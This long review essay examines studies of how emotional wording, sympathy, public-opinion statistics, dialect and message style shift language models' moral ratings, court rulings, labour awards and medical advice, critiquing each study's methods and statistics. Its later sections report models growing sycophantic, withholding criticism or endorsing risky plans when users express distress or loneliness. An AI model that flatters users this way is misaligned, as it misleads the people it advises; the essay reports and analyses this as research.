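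*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) avoids this problem by adding short stories that have no bearing on the moral question. Ten are positive, ten negative and ten neutral, and the neutral ones show the effect of extra text alone. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), the emotional context could shift judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. Inferences about motive can't easily explain such shifts, so emotion probably affects judgements through more than reasonable inferences.

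### How much four people can tell us

Saim and Jiang conclude that humans don't show the systematic shifts found in models. Their evidence is the small study described earlier, in which four people rated 100 contested situations and, on average, gave slightly higher ratings with either positive or negative emotion. Only one of the four followed the models' usual pattern of higher ratings with positive emotion and lower ratings with negative emotion.

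The small number of people is a bigger problem than the number of situations. If we treat the four people as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for people's average response to a negative emotion runs from about −0.5 to +1.0. That interval excludes Qwen-3-8B's −1.15 but not GPT-5.1's −0.24. GPT-5.1's average shifts also lie within the range of the four individuals for both kinds of emotion. So there is some evidence that the most sensitive models differ from people, but hardly any that GPT-5.1 does.

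All four people gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse, as most of the models did. Anger consistently lowered the models' ratings, but the people disagreed about it, with average shifts ranging from −1.1 to +0.6. These figures are imprecise, because each person saw only about 17 angry narrators if the six negative emotions were equally common in the sample. But they suggest that models and people are more likely to differ over anger than over remorse.

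### Is a small shift a good sign?

Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's small shifts mean that it is robust or that it misses emotional cues that matter. They cite Sachdeva and van Nuenen's earlier study of the same Reddit forum, in which models overlooked emotional cues that people relied on.

GPT-5.1 seems to respond to emotion, even though negative emotions shifted its ratings by only −0.24 points on average. When the researchers left out remorse, the average shift grew to −0.47. If all six emotions were equally common, remorse must have raised the ratings by about 0.9 points, a fairly large rise that partly offset the drop from the other five. The rise would be smaller if remorse was more common than the other emotions.

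Larger models also seem to be better at recognising emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested how well researchers could read emotion categories from models' internal activations when a text contained no emotion words. Performance was 4.6–6.6% lower than on texts with emotion words in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but less than 2% lower in models with 8 or 9 billion. If this trend continues in larger models, their smaller shifts in judgement are not due to a failure to notice the emotion. They could still give it too little weight, but testing that would require cases in which the emotion ought to change the judgement.

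### Paying to punish unfairness

In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether emotion also affects models' decisions to punish when punishing, unlike rating an act, requires giving up points. In their game, one player divides 30 points with another, either equally or in their own favour, keeping at most 20. An observer with 10 points can accept the split or give up between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The observer gains nothing from punishing.

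The researchers had 1,017 people play 60 rounds each. They also used four models to create 4,068 artificial players, each given a description of one human participant. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. After seeing each split and again after deciding, players rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were.

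All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models' punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high. The price of punishing also affected the models' decisions less than it affected people's. This may be because points have no value to a model, although a point was worth only 0.01 yuan to the human players.

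To estimate how much feelings and price mattered, Wu and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each decision, then used Shapley values to measure how much each input contributed to the prediction. In the table, a positive contribution from emotion means that stronger negative feelings went with more punishment, and a negative contribution from price means that higher prices discouraged punishment.

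| Player | Contribution of emotion | Contribution of price | Effect of asking about feelings (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.189 | −0.286 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.567 | −0.229 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.556 | −0.182 | 1.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.444 | −0.091 | 2.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.079 | +0.142 | 5.13 |

The reasoning models responded to the price of punishment more like people did than GPT-3.5, which punished more when punishment cost more. But emotion predicted the reasoning models' decisions about three times as strongly as it predicted people's. As the price rose, the estimated effect of unfairness through emotion weakened in people but strengthened in the reasoning models.

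This does not show that the reported feelings caused the punishment. An unfair split could make a model both report a negative feeling and decide to punish, even if the report did not influence the decision. The player descriptions could do the same, because they included scores for sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity.

The last column is better evidence because it comes from an experiment that changed only whether players had to report their feelings. Asking people about their feelings raised the log-odds of punishment by 0.67, enough to raise a 50% probability to 66%. The same question would raise it from 50% to 67% for o3-mini, 85% for DeepSeek-R1, 92% for DeepSeek-V3 and over 99% for GPT-3.5. The comparison with people is rough because they played fewer rounds of this version, with more unequal splits.

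The four models' order in the experiment is the reverse of their order in the emotion column. Emotion predicted o3-mini's decisions better than the other models', but asking about emotion had the smallest effect on o3-mini. Much of o3-mini's correlation therefore probably comes from the split or the player description. The correlation doesn't show that reasoning makes models more emotional.

Wu and colleagues argue that the experiment rules out patterns learned from the training text as the explanation, but such patterns could still produce the result. After a model reports a strongly negative feeling, that report becomes part of the text it continues from. If it has learned from stories in which angry people punish, it can respond to its own report much as it responds to the word "anger" in Andy's case. Simply answering another question might also affect punishment. The researchers tested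 this in people by giving them a mathematics task instead, which did not increase punishment, but they do not describe such a test for the models.

### Does reasoning reduce the effect?

Asking about feelings had less effect on the two reasoning models, but other experiments give mixed results. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* reports that reasoning weakened the influence of emotional appeals but strengthened that of worked examples in the prompt. *Sparks of Rationality* finds that reasoning can make models more sensitive to emotion. In its experiments, a small Qwen3 model was either told to feel an emotion or had its activations changed directly. Disgust led to harsher moral condemnation and anger to more severe punishment.

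The difference may depend on whether the model treats the emotion as an instruction. In one example from *Sparks of Rationality*, the model worked out that a gamble had the higher expected value but avoided it because "the user wants me to show fear". Here, reasoning helped the model follow the instruction. When an emotion is only part of the scenario, reasoning may instead help a model identify it as irrelevant. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly.

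### Results from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Saim and Jiang's experiment on models released later in 2026, but several related studies include newer models. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people and six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, how observers would feel and react when someone broke a social norm. As the feelings people predicted grew stronger, the sanctions they predicted, such as gossip or confrontation, increased gradually. Several models predicted sanctions almost every time once the feeling was moderately strong. This resembles the jump in the punishment game, but it is again a correlation, and the models were predicting other people's behaviour.

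A tendency to punish doesn't have to involve emotion. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eleven models could pay to punish others in a game, and did so in a median of 97% of runs. Qwen3-8B never punished, although it had the largest average shifts in Saim and Jiang's experiment.

The effect can reverse when the feeling belongs to the person asking. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, took 200 posts from the forum that Saim and Jiang used. Seven models first judged each post as a story about somebody else and then replied to it as a message from the user. When a system message added that the user had been feeling lonely, the share of critical judgements missing from the replies rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points. For distress, the increase was 10.3 points.

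Unpleasant feelings made the replies more lenient, whereas in Saim and Jiang's experiment they usually lowered the ratings. But joy also increased leniency, by 7.8 points, so much of the effect may come from mentioning the user's personal life at all. Adding a neutral personal detail would test this. A reply that avoids the question also counts as lenient, so the models may have given no judgement rather than a more favourable one.

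*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models with users who wanted approval for a risky plan, such as leaving a job to write full time with six months of savings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it supported the plan. Expressing distress raised the average score to 31.5, from 18.6 in a conversation of the same length without emotion.

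| Company | Change in top model | Change in cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: +22.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: +19.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: +13.2 | GPT-5.4-mini: +10.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: −3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: +14.8 |

The change for Claude Opus 4.8 was not statistically significant. At Google and OpenAI, the more expensive model was slightly more sensitive than the cheaper one, so the link Saim and Jiang found between capability and stability does not hold for this kind of advice. But each figure comes from only three plans and 18 conversations per condition. The distressed users also gave new information. One said they were burnt out and could "only breathe" when writing, which is a reason to change careers as well as an expression of feeling.

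Emotion seems to matter much less when a prompt states how to decide. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to cases that an explicit rule already settled, and the models' decisions hardly changed. The effect was about a hundredth the size of the typical effect of wording on people's decisions.

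## Court decisions under sympathy and public anger

Experiments that have language models act as judges have produced mixed results, even though courts work with explicit rules, which seem to protect a model's decisions from emotional stories. GPT-4o was not swayed by details that made a defendant in a war crimes case sympathetic, although the same details had swayed real judges. In another experiment, five models awarded Chinese workers more money after seeing statistics about angry comments on social media.

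### A war crimes appeal for judges, students and GPT-4o

The war crimes experiment was first run on 31 US federal judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave the judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer of the Yugoslav army, had supported a Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that his support was "specifically directed" at those crimes.

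The researchers gave half of the judges a precedent that did not require specific direction, which favoured affirming the conviction, and the other half one that did, which favoured reversing it. They also replaced Perišić with one of two fictional defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Both had done the same things during the war, so there was no legal reason to convict one and acquit the other.

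The judges' affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percentage points, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 91 law students, the results were reversed: the students followed the precedent and were not noticeably influenced by sympathy, as Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*

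With only 31 judges, these estimates are imprecise. If about half of them saw each defendant, the 95% confidence interval for the 45-point difference runs from roughly 15 to 75 points. The experiment would probably have missed a 20-point effect of precedent. However, Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, also found little sign that precedent mattered when 299 judges from seven countries decided an international criminal appeal.

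In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the appeal to GPT-4o. Like the students, it was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. The journal version of the same title (Posner and Saran, 2026) adds a check with many other models, which largely confirmed the result.

The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it explicitly to consider sympathy. Posner and Saran (2025) report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from a summary, written by the language model Claude and lightly edited by the researchers, which also concludes that formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. The experiment doesn't show that, because a model with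 the same architecture but different training might respond to sympathy, and so might GPT-4o in a case with a less decisive precedent.

Following the precedent may not have been the right answer. In 2013, the tribunal's real Appeals Chamber acquitted Perišić because the prosecution had not proved specific direction, but in 2014 it decided in another case that specific direction was not required. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent in their experiment as weak. GPT-4o may therefore have given it more weight than an experienced international lawyer would. The precedent's weakness would not, however, justify the judges treating Horvat and Vuković differently.

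### How much sympathy could the test have missed?

Posner and Saran's main result is about whether sympathy changed GPT-4o's decision to affirm or reverse. Sympathy could have shifted the model's log-odds without changing that decision, like the anger words when assault was already 95% likely.

Suppose the precedent makes a model 99% likely to affirm, which is a log-odds of 4.60. If the judges affirmed 27.5% of the time for one defendant and 72.5% of the time for the other, sympathy changed their log-odds by 1.94. The same change would lower the model's probability of affirming from 99% to 93%, so the model would reverse the conviction about seven times in 100 runs instead of once. A change of 0.30, the amount that "dissatisfaction" added in the assault audit, would lower the probability only to 98.7%, and detecting that difference would take thousands of runs.

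A model could be as sensitive to sympathy as the judges on the log-odds scale, yet its decisions could show almost no effect. The judges may have been easier to sway because the precedent left them uncertain. A fair comparison would need a case that is equally close for both, or direct access to the model's probabilities.

We can also learn little about emotional wording in general from the sympathetic details. They describe a man's character and his conduct after the war, and they appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, alongside a trial judgment that hardly changed. A brief full of words like "viciously" might have had a different effect. The evidence also comes from only four versions of one case, however often one runs the model.

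### GPT-5 and a car accident

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an experiment that 61 federal judges had already taken. The case was a dispute over which US state's law should apply to a car accident. The experimenters varied where the accident happened, whether the plaintiff or the defendant seemed more sympathetic, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might require the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might call for the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which gives the judge more room for interpretation.

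GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, significantly more often than the judges did. Since the model made no errors, sympathy cannot have changed any of its decisions, even under a flexible legal standard. This is evidence against the idea that sympathy fails to sway models only when a rigid rule determines the outcome.

In this experiment, an "error" is any departure from the outcome that the designers considered legally correct. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who departs from that outcome under a standard may be using the discretion that the standard allows. The choice between two states' laws is also a narrow technical question, which gives a model fewer ways to favour a sympathetic person than, for example, deciding how much money they should receive.

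### Is it a merit to respond to sympathy?

Posner and Saran argue that the "apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social consequences (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, 2025). They do not conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. It decided like a student, they write, and few people think students are better judges than professionals. Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture when he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

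Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court, quoted in the magazine Reason, shared this view and considered sensitivity to one's passionate responses a desirable part of judging. Justice Robert Jackson thought a dispassionate judge was as mythical as Santa Claus, but this only means that judges have feelings, not that their feelings improve their decisions.

*Heart Versus Head* (2015) points out that judicial oaths require judges to set aside their feelings about the parties. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, says that if the law and the evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". She can still say in a footnote that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. Unlike a silent departure from the law, these responses are open to criticism.

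The war crimes experiment is also a poor example of judges wisely departing from a rule. If requiring or not requiring specific direction leads to an unjust conviction, it is equally unjust for Horvat and Vuković, but the judges treated the two men differently because of their apparent character. Horvat's remorse may deserve some leniency, but courts usually grant that at sentencing, and this appeal concerned guilt. The judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendants' characteristics, so a higher court reading those reasons could not have corrected the effect.

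The experiment measured only a small part of what judges do, so it doesn't show whether experienced judges are better than students overall. They may be, because they know more law and have seen more witnesses lie, even if they are worse at ignoring a likeable defendant.

Posner's lecture makes a stronger case for human judges. He argues that rules decide cases in the courts' "official story", but that the real process also depends on experience and social context. A model learns the official story from published opinions. This could explain why GPT-4o ignored sympathy. If judges favour sympathetic defendants but leave the sympathetic facts out of their opinions, the training text won't connect those facts to the rulings.

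Under the standard used here, the response to sympathy in the war crimes case is a shortcut, because Horvat's regret is irrelevant to the legal test for guilt. Where the law authorises mercy or equity, as bankruptcy law does to a limited extent, ignoring a person's circumstances can be a mistake. People who want judges to respond to sympathy in other cases are asking for a different rule, and would have to say who may apply it and to whom.

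### Labour awards after statistics on public anger

Xie, He and colleagues, in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI* (2026), asked models for an amount of money instead of a yes-or-no decision. They took 10,000 Chinese court judgments on unpaid wages and similar disputes from 2019 to 2021 and removed the judges' reasoning and rulings. Five models then decided what the employer should pay. The researchers compared each award with the real one:

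$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{model's award} - \text{court's award}}{\text{court's award}}$$

An excess of 0.5 means the model awarded 50% more than the court. The models gave one set of awards without information about public opinion and another after seeing statistics from 309,642 comments on Douyin, a Chinese video platform. For each case, the prompt listed five topics, such as workers' income, and gave the number of comments, the share that were negative, the level of user engagement and the average number of replies for each topic.

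The last column of the table is calculated from the two average excesses. It shows how much the model's average award, as a multiple of the court's, rose between the two conditions.

| Model | Excess without opinion | Excess with opinion | Rise in average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 0.851 | 2.874 | 109% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.818 | 1.649 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.518 | 0.784 | 18% |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 1.263 | 1.460 | 9% |
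| DeepSeek V2.5 | 0.396 | 0.476 | 6% |

All five models awarded more than the real amount even without the statistics. With the statistics, the award from farui-plus, a model specialised in law, rose from 85% to 287% above the real one, while DeepSeek V2.5's barely changed.

The average for farui-plus depends heavily on one group of workers. The overall figures are simple averages over nine occupational groups, and the model's excess for elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, rose from 0.37 to 15.68. Without this group, the overall excess would have risen only from 0.91 to 1.27. The average also hides a fall from 4.16 to 0.66 for service and sales workers. The median excess across the groups still rose substantially, from 0.37 to 1.18.

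This measure easily produces such extreme values. If a court awarded 1,000 yuan and a model awarded 50,000, the excess is 49, but a model's award that is too low can never have an excess below −1. A few cases with small court awards can therefore dominate an average.

Another of the study's measures is even harder to interpret. It divides a model's deviation from the court's award after the model is given the opinion statistics by its deviation before, and Xie and colleagues read any value above 1 as amplification. If the first award was off by 1 yuan and the second by 1,000, the ratio is 1,000, and such cases push the averages into the hundreds. For farui-plus and service workers, the measure is 582, which would suggest enormous amplification, but the average excess fell by more than three yuan for every yuan the court awarded.

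The evidence that the excess rose is stronger than the evidence for how much it rose. Across five models and nine occupational groups, the excess rose in 42 of the 45 combinations, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Random variation is unlikely to explain this pattern.

### What changed besides public opinion

The two conditions also differed in their instructions. In the first, the prompt told the model to act as a judge who decides strictly by labour law, independently of outside factors such as public sentiment. Xie and colleagues write that in the second, the opinion statistics "replaced the original judicial context". The models therefore probably lost the instruction to follow labour law strictly when they received the statistics, and losing it could explain some or all of the increase.

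Two more runs would separate these causes. The first would keep the instruction and add the statistics, and the second would remove the instruction and add nothing. If the awards rose only in the second, public opinion would not be the cause.

The comment counts might also affect the amounts models name. The five broad topics had between 5,438 and 60,510 comments each, and experiments have shown that irrelevant numbers can influence people's and models' estimates, an effect known as anchoring. A model that reads "27,670 comments" shortly before naming an amount in yuan may name a higher amount. Changing the number of comments while keeping the negative share the same could test this.

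It is also unclear whether anger affected the result. The models saw only statistics about comments that a classifier had sorted into negative and non-negative. A negative comment can express worry or disappointment as easily as anger. In every broad topic, between 74% and 86% of the comments were negative, so the experiment did not compare an angry public with a calm one. The models may have treated the statistics as a sign of how serious the problem was, or as a hint that whoever wrote the prompt wanted public opinion to count.

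The study shows that replacing a legal instruction with statistics about public discontent can raise a model's awards. This is weak evidence about emotional wording, but it matters in practice because a court or company building such a system might well include similar background information.

### Victims, prestigious companies and expert witnesses

A person can attract sympathy even when the text has no emotional words. Sierra Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested this with the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to consider people more moral after someone has harmed them. In one pair of stories, a student, Lucia, lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia does the same thing in both, so her moral character should get the same rating.

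Liu ran each prompt in a separate chat until a model had given ten valid answers or made 30 attempts. On a scale from 1 to 9, the broken iPad raised Lucia's rating in all five models:

| Model | Lucia's iPad returned | Lucia's iPad broken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | +1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | +1.4 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | +0.7 |
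| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | +0.5 |

The average difference is 1.1 points, about twice the 0.5 points that an earlier study found in people. But the models were rating character and weren't asked whether the classmate should pay for the iPad. A model might rate Lucia as a better person without awarding her more money.

A second set of stories described a man sexually assaulting a woman at a party. In one version, she had first consented to intimacy and then wanted to stop. People in the earlier study rated her character lower in this version than when she had never consented. Liu found no such difference in the models, but the test had little chance of detecting one. Every model that answered gave the woman who had first consented an average of 9.0, the highest possible rating. Only the two ChatGPT models also rated the woman who had never consented, and they gave her the same score. A longer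 scale or a more ambiguous story might have revealed a difference.

The other tests concerned prestige, which can influence a judgement much as sympathy does. In an employment discrimination case, all five models awarded more against a prestigious company than against an ordinary one, by factors of between 1.6 and 3.1. The human benchmark was 3. Some of this difference might be legitimate, since courts in many US states may consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages. A single award of $325 million may account for much of Gemini's factor of 3.1. That award must have been against the prestigious company, because Gemini's ten awards against the ordinary one averaged $24.3 million and so totalled only $243 million. Without it, the factor would be about 1.9.

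The differences were smaller when the answer had a narrower range. For stealing from patients, DeepSeek gave a doctor about a year more in prison than a receptionist. The other three models that answered gave the two sentences less than four months apart, and two of them gave the receptionist the longer one. In a death penalty case, changing an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale changed the models' ratings by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 in people. Each version was run ten times and ratings sometimes ranged from 3 to 9, so most of these small differences could be due to chance.

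### A cue that models do not mention

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues had already shown that an incidental cue without emotional content could affect legal decisions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), they gave models a short text by a defendant, in either African American English or Standardized American English, and no other evidence. The models convicted 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. When the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life in prison and death, they chose death for 28% of the speakers of African American English and 23% of the others. Yet the newer models described African Americans favourably when a prompt named the group.

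These models are now old, but later work suggests bias against dialect speakers persisted. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found biased decisions in every model tested. Stating that a person spoke a dialect had a larger effect than showing text in that dialect, so naming a cue does not reliably make models disregard it.

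The dialect results suggest a possible limit to Posner and Saran's finding. GPT-4o could identify Horvat's regret as sympathetic and then dismiss it as irrelevant. A loaded adjective in a statement of facts may influence the model more as dialect does, if the model never evaluates whether the word is relevant.

### What could reconcile the results

**Model capability.** GPT-5 made no errors, and in the labour study the small Gemma and Qwen models changed their awards more than the far larger DeepSeek V2.5. This fits the pattern Saim and Jiang found in moral judgements. But ChatGLM-4-9B is also small, and its average award rose by only 9%, while the specialised farui-plus changed its awards the most. GPT-4o is also from the same generation as most of the models in the labour study. Posner and Saran's check with other models partly tests capability within the war crimes case. Nobody appears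 to have run the same models on both the appeal and the labour disputes.

The most important difference is probably whether the model has to make a decision or set an amount. The appeal had two possible outcomes, and a precedent favoured one of them. A small influence will rarely change such a decision, but it can change an award by 6% or 50% in every case. Liu's results fit this explanation, because prestige doubled the damages in most models but had only small or inconsistent effects on most of the prison sentences and ratings. However, the cases also differed in other ways. The comparison of a rule and a standard with GPT-5 tested whether the law's flexibility matters, but the model still had to choose between two answers.

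Horvat's regret was his own, the labour statistics described strangers' feelings, and the story about the iPad did not mention anyone's feelings. A model has good reason to treat these differently, as the law does. None of the experiments changed whose emotion was described while keeping the case and the question the same.

Horvat's regret was a detail in a long file, but the opinion statistics were prominent in the prompt and may have replaced the instruction to ignore public sentiment. A model could reasonably infer that it was supposed to use them. Posner and Saran tested part of this idea by telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy, but it still did not favour Horvat. Telling the model that a cue matters was therefore not enough when a precedent pointed to a clear answer. It might be enough when a model has to choose an amount that the law leaves open.

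A researcher could start testing these explanations together with one labour case, asking the same model whether the employer owes anything and, in a separate chat, how much. Every prompt would include the instruction to follow labour law, plus either a description of the worker's distress, a report of public anger, or a neutral passage of the same length. If the description of distress raised the amount but didn't change the decision about liability, the type of question would explain much of the disagreement between the experiments.

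## Medical advice and content moderation

If emotional wording has less effect on questions with a clear answer, it should hardly matter in school mathematics. In their study of users' emotions, Zhao and colleagues give exact figures for GSM8K, a collection of word problems. For each emotion, they tested the original problem with an emotional sentence added, and also a paraphrased version of the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the range across six emotions.

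| Model | No emotion | Emotional sentence added | Problem paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0 | 94.6–95.4 | 88.4–93.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7 | 92.9–94.9 | 87.0–92.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0 | 94.6–95.1 | 87.2–93.3 |
| Qwen3 | 93.9 | 93.7–94.2 | 86.7–92.7 |

Adding a sentence changed scores by at most 1.8 points, a drop that occurred when GPT-OSS was given an angry sentence. Paraphrasing lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The answer should depend on the numbers in the problem, which an added sentence leaves unchanged, but a paraphrase can blur a quantity or a condition. The same could happen in the medical studies below that had a language model rewrite the patient's whole message.

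On the social questions, where accuracy varied most, the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

Average accuracy can also hide changed answers, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Zhao and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. On five tasks, the program did at least as well as the average result from using one emotion for every question, and often better, so the most helpful emotion probably varies by question.

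### When distress is a symptom

A patient's distress can be part of the illness, whereas a user's mood doesn't change the answer to a mathematics problem. Sudden dread or agitation can accompany a heart attack, a severe allergic reaction or a lack of oxygen. Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, therefore takes distress into account. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on the Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale from 1 (most critical) to 5. One of its prompts puts patients in severe distress at level 2.

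*CG-Probes* (2026) describes a scheme for grading cancer patients' messages, which its researchers designed with oncologists. It has separate scales for physical and psychological urgency. On the psychological scale, suicidal thoughts count for more than emotional tone. A patient who cries every day and can't cope gets grade 1, while one who calmly writes "I no longer want to live" gets grade 2, the highest. Dramatic wording alone doesn't raise the grade.

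The weight a dramatic description deserves also depends on who gives it. Suppose that 10% of patients with some complaint have an emergency. A patient who reports symptoms accurately says "worst pain ever" in 60% of emergencies and 2% of other cases, so the phrase raises the probability of an emergency from 10% to 77%. A patient who habitually exaggerates says it in 90% of emergencies and 45% of other cases. The same words from this patient raise the probability only to 18%.

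*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this adjustment. It used 100 cases with known urgency, in which a simulated patient revealed the symptoms one message at a time. The patient reported them accurately, amplified them, played them down or clung to a self-diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest of the seven models gave the correct reporting style a probability of about 80%. But the models' errors about urgency stayed roughly the same as more symptoms came in. When the researchers added a model's own guess about the style to the question, several of the medium-sized and large models became more accurate, so they had apparently worked out how the patient was reporting without making full use of it.

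Urgency should depend on the medical condition, which was the same for every style, although a patient who plays down pain gives the model less evidence. Even when patients reported accurately, the models rated only 54% to 95% of the urgent cases as emergencies, so tone was not the main problem. All seven are older open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so newer ones may do better.

### Optimistic and pessimistic instructions

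A developer's instructions can also carry emotion. In *Affective-ROPTester*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models predict retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can blind premature babies. The models read the hospital admission notes of 331 babies and rated each baby's risk as low, medium or high. The correct ratings came from the final diagnoses and were split about evenly among the three levels. The instructions had a negative, neutral or positive slant, while the notes stayed the same.

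| Model | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 33.5% | 37.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 37.8% | 40.8% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 40.2% | 43.5% | 49.2% |
| o4-mini | 49.5% | 55.0% | 53.5% |
| o3-mini | 50.8% | 54.1% | 57.1% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. All five models were more accurate with positive instructions than with negative ones, by 4 to 17 percentage points. In one analysis, a model rated 77% of the low-risk babies as high-risk after negative instructions, 50% after neutral ones and 21% after positive ones. The researchers conclude that positive emotional framing reduces bias.

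However, the positive instructions also made a claim about how common the disease is. They told the model that it was a doctor who "believes that most cases can successfully avoid retinopathy", and a model that accepts this should lower its estimates even if it ignores the optimism. The claim was true of the full set of hospital records, where about 70% of the babies were low-risk, but not of the test, where two thirds developed the disease. It improved accuracy only because the models had been overestimating the risk, and it would make a model that underestimated the risk less accurate. Accuracy also counts a false alarm and a missed case of severe disease equally, although only the missed case could leave a child blind.

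Two more runs would show how much the emotion contributed, one stating the claim in neutral language and the other giving the model a cheerful manner without the claim. The prediction should depend on facts such as the baby's birth weight and how early it was born. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 a step-by-step checklist of such risk factors, its accuracy rose from 36% to 59%, more than any emotional slant achieved.

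### Expressive patients

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the patients' messages instead of the instructions. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. In one version, a language model rewrote each message in "colorful" language to imitate a patient with a dramatic disposition. In another, it made the patient sound unsure. Other edits had nothing to do with emotion.

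Four models, including GPT-4, then answered the patients. The researchers recorded whether the model advised each patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or another medical resource. The patient's condition should determine all three. Because a model may answer the same message differently each time, the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they asked again about the original message. The table shows how often advice about managing at home changed after this subtraction.

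| Edit | Made by | Additional changes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | Language model | 12.9 |
| Uncertain language | Language model | 9.8 |
| Gender swapped | Language model | 7.8 |
| Gender markers removed | Language model | 7.4 |
| Typing errors | Fixed rule | 7.0 |
| Exclamation marks | Fixed rule | 6.8 |
| Extra spaces | Fixed rule | 6.4 |
| All lower case | Fixed rule | 6.0 |
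| All capitals | Fixed rule | 5.4 |

The models were sensitive to almost any change. Colourful language had the largest effect, but extra spaces, which carry no emotion, had half as much. Removing gender markers is a fairer comparison than adding spaces, because the same language model wrote both those versions and the colourful ones. The effect of colourful language was about 5.5 points larger than that of removing gender markers, which is a rough estimate of what the expressive style itself added. The margins of error on both effects are several points wide.

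The expressive messages scored slightly less negative than the originals on an automatic measure of sentiment, so they did not convey more distress either. The researchers checked the rewritten messages by hand, but a patient who describes their pain as "really bad" has arguably reported worse pain than one who describes it as "bad".

Some of the changes in advice were dangerous. Among the cases with a clinician's verdict, colourful language increased wrong advice to stay at home by 5.9 points. Overall accuracy did not change, so other changes must have corrected about as many mistakes as these created. The researchers describe the result as brittleness and do not claim that any particular edit reliably pushes the advice in one direction.

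Do people react to style in the same way? Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, put similar messages to four models and 36 medical students. Their instructions for colourful language asked for exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really". They conclude that the models were more sensitive to style than the students. The conclusion rests on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the edited one:

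$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

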